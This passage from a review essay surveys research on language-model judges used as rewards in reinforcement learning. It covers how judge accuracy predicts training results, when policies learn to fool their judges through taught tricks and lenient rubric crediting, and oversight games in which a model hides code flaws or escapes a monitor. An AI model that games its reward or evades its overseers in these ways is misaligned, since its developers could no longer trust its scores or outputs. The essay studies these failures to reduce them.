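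Training a judge for longer could have the same effect. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points during training and used each version to train a policy. The judge scored 79.2% on the fixed test after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced the better policy, so choosing the judge with the highest test accuracy would have been a mistake.

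The reversal doesn't show that reasoning does harm, because the answer-only judges learned from labelled verdicts by supervised training, while the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning. The reference is also an answer-only model, so it may share preferences with the answer-only judges. All the models come from the Qwen3 family. Each setting had one run, and the intervals in the table cover only the uncertainty from the reference's comparisons, not variation between training runs. Ratings can also change quickly. In a related run, a policy's rating rose from 414 to 542 in ten steps, more than several of the leads in the table.

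Raychev and colleagues tried to check the reversal with a different judge, Qwen3-235B, on stories from two of the settings. It preferred the answer-only side's stories in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% interval of about 42% to 63%), which neither confirms nor refutes the reference's ranking. The count was 17 of 40 in the setting with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 in the one with 14-billion-parameter judges. Repetition in the stories is another reason to doubt the ranking. When the judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the answer-only side's best checkpoint shared the same opening line. A reader who saw many of them would probably count that as a fault, but the reference compares only two stories at a time, so it can't detect the repetition.

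A mismatch between a judge's test accuracy and its value in training also appears on other tasks. Xie and colleagues used their probes as fixed judges to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on science questions. GPT-4o then graded the trained policies. The policy's score before training was 0.232.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
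| 0.6 billion parameters, probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7 billion, probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion, probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion, probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8 billion, written verdict | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The most accurate judge trained the worst policy. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes scored too many answers near the maximum, which leaves GRPO few differences to learn from, however accurate the verdicts are. The comparison covers only one policy, and the researchers fitted new probes for training, so the accuracies in the table weren't measured on the exact probes used in training.

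Zhang and colleagues found more evidence that the spread of scores matters. They compared judges that answer true or false for each criterion with judges that rate it from 0 to 10. With the 20-billion-parameter judge, ratings agreed with a panel of three stronger models less often than true-or-false answers did, but training on ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings produced fewer ties, so more groups of answers provided a training signal. The gains were mostly small, such as 0.164 with ratings and 0.158 with true-or-false answers on a medical test.

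In the same experiments, the 20-billion-parameter judge produced a better policy than the 3-billion-parameter one in 15 of 16 matched comparisons of true-or-false verdicts and ratings. This supports using stronger judges, but GPT-OSS-120B, which graded the policies, belongs to the same family as the larger judge and may favor the same kinds of answers.

### Whether judge benchmarks predict training results

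Developers usually choose a judge by its score on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (2025) provides a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, and on most of them the judge must pick the one correct answer out of four. The paper also tests how well the score predicts a judge's performance in two uses. In one, best-of-N selection, a fixed model wrote 16 answers to each question and the judge picked one. Across 113 judges, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers.

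The paper reports reinforcement learning runs with 17 of the judges. Low-scoring judges tended to produce worse policies, but judges with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring judges barely improved the policy, mainly those built from a different starting model than the policy. The paper concludes that high accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

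*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports even weaker correlations for judges of personal preferences. The rank correlation between a judge's benchmark score and the quality of the policy it trained was 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37 on three benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. These values appear to come from ranking only six judges, so the differences between the three correlations mean little.

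In selection, the judge grades answers from a model that never changes, whereas in training the policy moves towards answers that the judge overrates. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy as the share of answer pairs that a judge ranks correctly, and points out that this share depends on which pairs the test contains. A judge can therefore do well on a benchmark's answers and badly on those that the policy writes.

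This may explain why test accuracy did predict training results in Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter agent that operates phone apps, and measured each judge's accuracy on attempts at tasks from AndroidWorld, the same environment they used for training. The built-in rule-based checker agreed with human annotators 94.6% of the time, and the agent trained with it succeeded on 54.6% of the easy tasks. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the figures were 92.2% and 45.4%.

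Two other judges, GPT-5.2 and a Qwen model, were both 88.8% accurate, but GPT-5.2 leaned toward missing successes and Qwen toward rewarding failures. Of the attempts GPT-5.2 marked as successes, 93.7% were correct, compared with 80.2% for Qwen. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 reached 42.6% and the one trained with Qwen reached 39.9%, which fits the idea that rewarding failures does more harm than missing successes. The researchers call this only suggestive, because the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training. The rule-based checker's lead should also count for less, because the same kind of checker scored the final agents.

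Two judges with similar or even identical accuracy can perform differently when a policy is trained against them. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that among judges that performed similarly on a fixed test, the more capable ones held up better in training. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies with two related judges. The policy exploited the more accurate judge (0.979) in all three runs and the less accurate one (0.933) in only one. The researchers had taught the starting policies a set of tricks, and some of them fooled the more accurate judge more easily. Ordinary answers rarely contain such tricks, so the accuracy figure hardly reflected this weakness.

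### Errors that overall accuracy hides

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) examined what a policy learns from its judge that carries over to questions it never trained on. In 814 runs, they trained policies with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer received a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward only if the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer.

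One judge, a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters, accepted so many wrong answers at its default threshold that the policies learned to answer everything. The researchers made it stricter, until it accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. At that setting it rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Republic. After training, the Llama policy refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, even though none of those questions had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so it still knew most of them.

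To test the cause, Yue and Vance copied the judge's rejections at a more lenient threshold and changed only the verdicts on those 12 questions, out of 750 in the training set. The policy refused 5% of the former-state capitals it had known when all 12 answers were accepted, and 90% when all 12 were rejected. Changing the verdicts on 1.6% of the questions would barely change a judge's benchmark accuracy, but it determined how the policy handled a whole category of questions. Overall refusal rates didn't reveal the problem either. Across all new questions, policies trained with the strict judges refused 25.5 answers they had known per 100 questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with equally frequent random rejections.

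A much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, avoided this blind spot, and policies trained with it kept answering the questions about former states. But very little of its knowledge passed to the policies. On new questions, they gave about one more correct answer in a hundred than policies trained without a judge, each rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own earlier answers.

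## Whether the judge's own ability or its lead over the policy limits exploitation

Claude Sonnet 5.5, which avoided the blind spot about former states, was a more accurate judge than the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. It was also much further ahead of the policies that Yue and Vance trained, so their experiment can't show which advantage helped. Wang compares two explanations: the judge's lead over the policy protects it from exploitation (the gap account), or exploitation depends on the judge's own error rate, whichever policy is being trained (the judge account).

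Most experiments can't separate the effect of the judge's ability from the effect of its lead over the policy, because they change the judge and keep the policy the same. Replacing a small judge with a larger one from the same family usually raises both. This applies to Gao and colleagues' finding that larger judges allow longer training, and to Kenton and colleagues' finding that weakening an already weak judge lets the policy exploit it faster. To separate the two effects, researchers have to train different policies against the same judge, or find a worse judge with a larger lead.

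### What this means for the most capable models

Under both accounts, a developer training a small model should use the most capable judge available. The accounts differ for the developer of the most capable model, who has no stronger judge. If protection comes from the judge's lead over the policy, this developer has none, and a judge from the previous generation starts out behind the policy and falls further behind during training. The developer can still improve the judge if protection comes from its accuracy, for example by giving it reference answers or more time to reason.

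Some evidence suggests that a model can judge usefully without a lead over the policy. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of open-ended mathematics problems, three models graded the individual steps of their own solutions, and their grades matched human grades more often than their steps were correct. This is a low bar, because a judge that accepted every step would match human grades exactly as often as the steps were correct. Exceeding it means only that a model rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones.

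Zhou found that changing the procedure can make the same model a far better judge. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge accepted 72% of the policy's wrong answers when told to recompute each answer and reject it if unsure, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. The judge and the policy were the same model, but the policy's reasoning was suppressed, which gave the judge a large lead in practice. The judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the policy was right only about 20% of the time. A frontier developer might create a similar lead by giving the judge more computation than the policy, but only on problems the judge can solve. On a programming task, writing its own solution first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse because most of its solutions were wrong.

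Zhou also had Llama-3.1-8B judge its own answers. Before training, it accepted only 13% of its wrong answers, compared with 65% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. During training, the gap between its acceptance rate and its accuracy grew less than Qwen3's did. Neither judge was a stronger model than its policy, so the judge's own ability explains the difference better than its lead over the policy does, although the two models also differ in many other ways.

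### Wang's twelve pairings

Wang designed the arithmetic experiment to compare the two accounts directly. Wang first trained both Qwen2.5 policies on 2,000 worked solutions, after which they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. Wang then used reinforcement learning to train the smaller policy against seven fixed judges and the larger one against five, all without reference answers. Each of these 12 pairings had two to four runs, for a total of 42. In 11 of the pairings, the judge was at least as large as the policy.

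Wang defines the capability gap by comparing the judge's AUC on the policy's answers with the policy's accuracy, both before training:

$$\text{gap} = \text{logit}(\text{AUC}) - \text{logit}(\text{accuracy}), \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The logit maps both numbers to an unbounded scale, with 0.5 at zero. For the 3-billion-parameter judge and the smaller policy, the judge's AUC is 0.844 and the policy's accuracy is 0.33, so the gap is 1.69 − (−0.71) = 2.40. For the 7-billion-parameter judge and the larger policy, the AUC is 0.873 and the accuracy is 0.61, so the gap is 1.49. The 3-billion-parameter judge has the lower AUC but the larger lead, so the gap account predicts that its policy will take at least as long to fool it as the larger policy takes to fool the 7-billion-parameter judge, and will fool it to no greater degree.

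Instead, the smaller policy reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 after about 26 steps, while the larger policy needed about 90 steps against the better judge. Wang also measured the plateau, the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150, which was 0.82 for the 3-billion-parameter judge and 0.41 for the 7-billion-parameter one. When the fooled fraction reached 0.3, the smaller policy had also moved less far from its starting point, with a KL divergence of 5.0 to 7.3 against 13.5 to 15.8 for the larger policy, so faster change per step does not seem to explain why it needed fewer steps.

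A second pair gave the same result. The 1.5-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over the smaller policy (1.76) than the 3-billion-parameter judge had over the larger policy (0.99). Yet the smaller policy reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 after 19 steps, while the larger policy took 37.

The table shows the six pairings in which both models came from the Qwen2.5 family. The last column gives greedy accuracy on the held-out problems.

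| Judge (parameters) | Policy (parameters) | Gap | AUC | Steps to a fooled fraction of 0.3 | Plateau | Accuracy, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 1.76 | 0.740 | 14.0 | 0.975 | 33% to 9% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.29 | 0.677 | 17.0 | 0.965 | 61% to 43% |
| 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 2.40 | 0.844 | 17.4 | 0.816 | 33% to 25% |
| 3 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.99 | 0.808 | 22.5 | 0.654 | 61% to 59% |
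| 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 2.75 | 0.885 | 49.4 | 0.374 | 33% to 33% |
| 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.49 | 0.873 | 44.8 | 0.414 | 61% to 61% |

The last two rows are the hardest for the gap account to explain. Moving from the smaller to the larger policy cuts the 7-billion-parameter judge's lead by 1.26, but the plateau barely changes, and even that small difference disappears once Wang corrects for right answers that the grading program misread. Replacing that judge with the 3-billion-parameter one for the smaller policy cuts the lead by only 0.35, yet the plateau more than doubles. If the lead protected the judge, the larger cut should have raised the plateau more.

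Across all 12 pairings, the plateau had a rank correlation of −0.69 with AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so policies tended to end up fooling the more discriminating judges less. The plateau's correlation with the gap was −0.30, and the interval includes zero. The evidence is weaker on how quickly policies fooled the judges. The number of steps to a fooled fraction of 0.3 had a correlation of 0.51 with AUC and 0.15 with the gap, and both intervals include zero.

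In these runs, a better judge limited the damage but did not improve the policy. Under the 7-billion-parameter judge, both policies finished training as accurate as they began, yet the judge accepted more of their held-out answers, rising from 47% to 58% for the smaller policy and from 66% to 78% for the larger one. Only the larger policy had clearly improved when trained with an answer key (by 5.4 points), so only its lack of progress is evidence against the judge.

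### Weak points in the comparison

Wang's data favor the judge account but don't formally separate it from the gap account. The two measures' correlations with the plateau differ by 0.38, and the 95% interval for that difference just reaches zero. The accounts are hard to separate mainly because, for any one policy, the gap is the logit of the AUC minus a constant, so both measures rank the smaller policy's seven judges in the same order. Only a comparison between policies can distinguish the accounts, and the data include only two policies. The intervals are also too narrow, because they treat the 12 pairings as independent even though they share judges and policies.

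The definition of the gap is also open to question. A judge that flips a coin has an AUC of 0.5 and a logit of zero, which gives it a lead of 0.71 over the smaller policy, so a positive gap doesn't mean the judge is ahead in any ordinary sense. The formula also weights the judge's AUC and the policy's accuracy equally, and giving the accuracy less weight would fit the results better. Wang chose the two pairs by the ratio of the models' sizes, before any run with the 3-billion-parameter judge, and added this formula after seeing the results. In the main pair, the same lead is larger by either the size ratio or the formula, since the judges had 6.3 and 4.9 times as many parameters as their policies.

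One of Wang's main pre-registered tests favored the gap account. Under the 7-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 in about 90 steps, compared with an estimated 192 for the smaller policy. Wang gives this result little weight because 0.5 is just above the level where both policies settled, so whether a run crosses it depends on small fluctuations. Only one of the smaller policy's four runs crossed it. At a threshold of 0.3, also pre-registered, the difference disappears, and under the 3-billion-parameter judge the larger policy takes longer. Wang's reading is reasonable, but a result that changes with the threshold only weakly supports either account.

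Only the pairing of Qwen3-0.6B with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy had a judge smaller than its policy. The policy fooled this judge about as much as it fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge (plateaus of 0.980 and 0.965, respectively), and no sooner. This gives no sign that the gap between judge and policy matters, but it is a poor test. The small judge solved almost as many problems as the policy (58.5% against 61%), it came from a different model family, and the larger judge's plateau of 0.965 left almost no room for a worse result. A 0.5-billion-parameter judge from the policy's own family would have been a better test, but Wang left it out because its AUC was 0.581, below the 0.60 the study required.

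All the runs used the same task and prompt, with no KL penalty. The judges had at most 8 billion parameters and answered Yes or No without reasoning. The results are therefore most relevant to small policies with judges that are at least as capable. They provide very little evidence about a policy that has clearly become more capable than its judge, which is the case that matters most for frontier models.

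### Evidence that a stronger policy is harder to judge

The main theory behind the gap account comes from Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, who treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to get past it. Each side has an Elo rating, and the overseer wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Here $E_G$ is the overseer's rating in the game and $E_H$ is the other model's. An overseer with an equal rating wins half the time, and one 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. The formula depends only on the difference in ratings, which looks like the gap account.

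But these ratings measure skill at the game, and Engels and colleagues also model how that skill grows with general ability. In the middle range, they treat each rating as a linear function of general ability, with slope $m_G$ for the overseer and $m_H$ for the other model. If the slopes are equal, only the lead in general ability matters, as in the gap account. If $m_H$ is zero, a more capable model is no better at getting past the overseer, and the result depends only on the overseer's ability, as in the judge account. Which account is right therefore depends on the slopes and can differ between tasks.

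The researchers estimated the slopes in four games, measuring general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. In Debate, where the overseer hears two models argue for opposite answers, the debaters' game rating stayed flat as their general ability increased, while the overseer's rose. The same happened in Wargames, a simulated scenario in which an AI system tries to escape its monitor. In Mafia, a game of hidden roles, both game ratings rose, but the overseers' rose faster.

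Backdoor Code, where one model hides a flaw in a program and the other looks for it, was the worst case for the overseer. The attackers' rating rose steeply, while the overseers' rating barely rose. But more capable attackers won more often because more of their programs worked, not because they hid their flaws better.

These results support the gap account less than the formula suggests, and they don't involve training. The researchers prompted the models to deceive, so the models didn't have thousands of updates in which to learn an overseer's errors. Engels and colleagues also set aside cases where a trusted overseer is stronger than the model it oversees, calling oversight "unnecessary" there. Wang's runs suggest that this is too optimistic when the overseer supplies the reward. Late in training, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted about half of the wrong answers from policies about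 a fifth and a fifteenth of its size.

Engels and colleagues consider judges that are weaker than the model they supervise. They calculate the chance of success for a chain of overseers, each supervising a slightly more capable model. When the final model is 400 points ahead of the first overseer, the estimated chance ranges from 9.4% in Wargames to 51.7% in Debate, where guessing would succeed half the time.

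A larger problem for the judge account is that a judge's error rate depends on whose solutions it grades. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models solved problems and graded one another's solutions without reference answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the stronger model's errors weren't simply on harder problems. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern. The paper found that weaker models make more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while a strong model can make one early mistake and reason consistently from it.

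The judge account is consistent with this only if "error rate" means the judge's error rate on answers from the policy being trained. Wang's AUC measures accuracy on those answers, so it already includes some effect of the policy's ability: the same judge has a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers. Wang's results are therefore evidence against an additional effect of the gap between judge and policy, but they don't show how fast a judge's accuracy falls as policies improve.

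Zhou and colleagues found that, with strong solvers, using GPT-4o as the judge instead of a 7-billion-parameter model made little difference. Filtering out the solutions the judge rejected raised accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points with either judge. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy (the average of a judge's accuracy on right and on wrong solutions) levelled off at about 65% as judges became more capable. This is discouraging for frontier developers who hope a better judge can make up for the lack of a lead over the policy. But these were ordinary solutions from models that had not been trained against a judge.

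Few experiments train different policies against the same judge, and their results disagree. Raychev and colleagues trained policies of several sizes against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. An 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, a 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, and smaller ones near the end of the run, as the gap account predicts. Gao and colleagues found almost no difference between their two policies, but noted that this contradicted some of their other internal findings.

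### Combining the judge's errors with the policy's habits

Lyu and colleagues tested a more specific idea, that a policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes writes it and the judge sometimes rewards it. They call the product of these two rates the trick's exposure. Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. A trick that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. One that appears in only 0.5% of them but fools the judge 90% of the time earns about 1.2, so the policy should learn it later, even though the judge is more vulnerable to it.

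The researchers taught a 1.5-billion-parameter policy to use 14 such tricks at different rates, such as answering with a lone bracket or with the words "Thought process:", and then trained it against seven fixed judges. The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the trick that took hold first was the one with the highest exposure. That trick was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of the 12 runs, and the one the policy wrote most often in only 2. In six further runs with two tricks each, the researchers recorded their predictions in advance, and the trick with the higher exposure took hold first every time.

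The policy still matters, but its habits matter more than its general ability. Two equally capable policies could exploit different weaknesses in the same judge, or none, if they start out writing different things. The experiment can't show how common such tricks are when no one teaches them to the policy. Before teaching, the policy wrote them in only 19 of about 175,000 answers, and it didn't exploit the judge in the runs where the researchers taught it no tricks. The judges also had reference answers, unlike Wang's, so a fluent wrong solution was much less likely to fool them.

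With the same judges, Lyu and colleagues found exploitation on problems that the untrained policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, but not on problems that it solved five to seven times. On the harder problems, a trick that the judge accepts is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so GRPO reinforces it about 2.6 times as strongly as on the easier ones. A policy that is weak for its task can therefore be more likely to exploit its judge, even though its weakness gives the judge a larger lead.

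Exposure predicts only which trick the policy adopts first. In the six runs where a second trick later took hold, the judge accepted the second more often than the first. Once most answers in a group use the same trick, another can spread only if the judge accepts it more often, so the judge's errors matter more as training goes on. This may be why Wang found a clearer link between a judge's AUC and how deeply policies fooled it than between AUC and how soon they fooled it.

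## Weaker and stronger judges applying the same rubric

If exploitation depends mainly on the judge's errors, replacing only the judge should change how much exploitation occurs. Wang's runs suggest this for arithmetic, where each answer is right or wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar test on open-ended medical and scientific questions, which the judge grades with rubrics. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained the same policy twice in each field, once with a weaker judge and once with a stronger one.

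### How a lenient verdict becomes reward

As in the earlier formula, the reward was the combined weight of the criteria the judge accepted, divided by the total weight of all criteria. The paper's method also allows negative weights, but these rubrics had none.

Suppose a patient taking the blood thinner warfarin asks about ibuprofen, and the policy answers: "Be careful with ibuprofen, and ask your pharmacist first. Watch for unusual bruising." The table shows how two judges might score this answer on an invented rubric.

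| Criterion | Weight | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | 5 | No | Yes |
| Names at least two warning signs of bleeding | 3 | No | No |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The lenient judge counts the word "careful" as a mention of the bleeding risk. An answer that states the risk earns no more than one that hints at it, so this judge's reward doesn't train the policy to state it.

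### Was the weaker judge more capable than the policy?

Mahmoud and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy, with 12,519 medical and 19,806 science training prompts. To choose the judges, they had several models grade the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 prompts in each field. They compared each model's verdicts with the majority vote of the panel described earlier (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and picked one judge with high agreement and one with low.

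| Judge | Agreement, medical | Wrongly credited, medical | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |

The "wrongly credited" columns show shares of all verdicts, not of unmet criteria, so they aren't false-positive rates in the sense used so far. A judge's size was a poor predictor of its agreement with the panel. GPT-OSS-20B, a sixth the size of the stronger judge, agreed with the panel on 90% to 91% of verdicts. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters agreed on only 62% to 68%, and almost all of its disagreements came from giving too much credit.

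"Weaker" and "stronger" here compare the judges with each other. Whether both are also stronger than the policy depends on how GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, compares with Qwen2.5-7B, the policy. In *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), GPT-4o-mini scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning (63.1 to 56.3), and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (40.2 to 36.4), but lower on the MATH benchmark (70.2 to 75.5). The weaker judge was therefore probably somewhat more capable than the policy on medical and scientific questions.

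The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was much further ahead of the policy in medicine. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, at its highest reasoning setting, the model nearly matches OpenAI's o3 and clearly beats GPT-4o on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. The experiment therefore compares a judge that has a small lead over the policy with one that has a large lead.

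### How much each judge was exploited

A judge only slightly stronger than the model being trained gave little protection against exploitation. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the exploitation rate, which is the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Overall, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B.

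The paper concludes that a stronger judge reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. It is less certain that some exploitation remains, because the exploitation rate also counts the judge's random errors, which alone could produce a low, flat rate.

Training with the weaker judge still helped somewhat. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by the middle of the run, then fell to 0.36. In Wang's runs, by contrast, the judges' scores rose with almost no real improvement.

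The researchers also trained policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters on the medical prompts, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* shows GPT-4o-mini scoring roughly level with the 14-billion-parameter model and mostly behind the 32-billion-parameter one (63.1 against 69.0 on MMLU-Pro). The exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for all three sizes. If being stronger than the policy protected the judge, exploitation should have been worse for the larger policies. The judge's final scores were similar across sizes, but the panel scored the larger policies higher, so a smaller part of their reward was unconfirmed by the panel.

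This fits the judge account and adds a case that Wang's data barely cover, in which the policy is more capable than its judge. But each configuration had only one run, and general benchmarks only roughly measure how much better one model is than another at medicine.

As a check, another model, GPT-4.1, graded the medical policies on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, which has different prompts and rubrics written by physicians.

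| Training step | Weaker judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weaker judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost 19% of its gain, calculated from the paper's scores (the paper reports a quarter). With the stronger judge, the score kept rising until step 350 and then levelled off.

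Longer answers tend to score higher on HealthBench, which may account for some of these gains. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a correction that subtracts a fixed amount for each character beyond 2,000. The amount is 0.0000294 for the HealthBench Professional version of the benchmark and 0.0000784 for HealthBench Hard. With the stronger judge, the policy's average answer grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. The smaller correction would cut its gain from about 0.096 to 0.056, and the larger one would eliminate it. These estimates are only rough, because neither correction was designed for the version that Mahmoud and colleagues used. The length effect probably doesn't undermine the stronger judge's advantage, because answers to the medical training rubrics grew even longer with the weaker judge (4.1 times their original length, against 2.8 times with the stronger judge).

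### The same mistakes in different amounts

Mahmoud and colleagues also examined why the judges gave credit wrongly. For each of 53,447 cases, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the explanations from the judge and the panel and wrote one sentence on what the judge had failed to enforce. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into three groups.

In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion, such as listing one warning sign where the rubric asked for two. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied, like the bleeding risk in the example. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a statement that was on the right topic but made a different claim. For example, an answer that warns about ibuprofen upsetting the stomach might earn credit for the bleeding criterion.

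The proportions of each kind of error were nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the errors reflect weaknesses in rubric checking generally, rather than in one model. But both judges used the same rubrics, which could also explain the similarity. If about a third of the criteria that are easy to misjudge have several parts, any judge will make many errors of the first kind. The categories are also broad enough that two judges could be vulnerable to quite different wordings and still show the same mix of errors.

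### A stopping signal that needs no second judge

The weaker judge's scores kept rising until the end or nearly the end of training, so they couldn't be used to decide when to stop. The panel's scores could, but they required three frontier models to grade every answer. Mahmoud and colleagues propose another signal, the self-internalization gap, which takes less compute because it uses only the policy's own probabilities.

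They first show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each test prompt. They then calculate how likely the same policy would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of an answer, with or without the rubric in the prompt. If the averages are −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, $\Delta$ is −0.3, so a typical token is about 74% as likely without the rubric as with it. As the policy learns what the criteria require, its ordinary answers become more like those it writes with the rubric in the prompt, and $\Delta$ moves towards zero. If it learns only to exploit the judge's errors, $\Delta$ should stop improving.

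In the four main runs, $\Delta$ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 over training, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. However, stopping at the right time helped only slightly. Across the three policy sizes, choosing the version with the best $\Delta$ lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score (out of 100), compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for choosing the version that the judge scored highest. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead looks for exploitation in the training answers.

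The untrained model could already meet most of the medical rubric's criteria when it was shown them. With the rubric, it scored 0.75 with the panel, about twice the score that the 7-billion-parameter policy reached without the rubric after training with the weaker judge.

### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

Both $\Delta$ and the panel's score take the rubric as the standard. To test the rubric itself, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original policy's answers to 500 medical prompts with those of the policy trained with the stronger judge. The panel did this with and without the rubric. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. The table shows the ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

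| Quality | Original policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A stronger judge reduced this problem. In GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weaker judge and by 0.95 with the stronger one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. But the trained policy remained below the original in every run.

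The size of the reversal depends on who compares the answers and which prompts are used. Under the instructions for the comparison without a rubric, a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate answer, which counts against the style that training produced. Among comparisons with a clear winner, the panel preferred the original in 82% on the researchers' own medical prompts but only 57% on HealthBench prompts.

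*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger disagreement between judges. The researchers trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policies with rubrics, then had two models compare the trained and untrained policies' answers without the rubrics. In medicine, one model preferred the untrained policy in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. In science, one preferred it in 90% of pairs and the other in 1%. The medical result is therefore better established than the scientific one, though neither comparison used human raters.

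### Why the rubric rewards worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. When a model classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria for the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, and 8.6% was on criteria for the absence of something, such as errors or invented details. Listing the facts an answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could be misleading or bloated.

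The changes during training fit this explanation. The share of criteria for including things that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met for leaving things out fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. When it met more of the inclusion criteria on a given prompt, its answer also tended to be longer and contain more incorrect claims. The share of claims that were wrong was unrelated to how many inclusion criteria it met, so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims.

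This evidence is correlational because the researchers never changed the balance of the rubrics. Length, rubric scores and errors all rose over the same training steps, so any of them could appear to cause the others, or some other part of the training could have caused all three increases.

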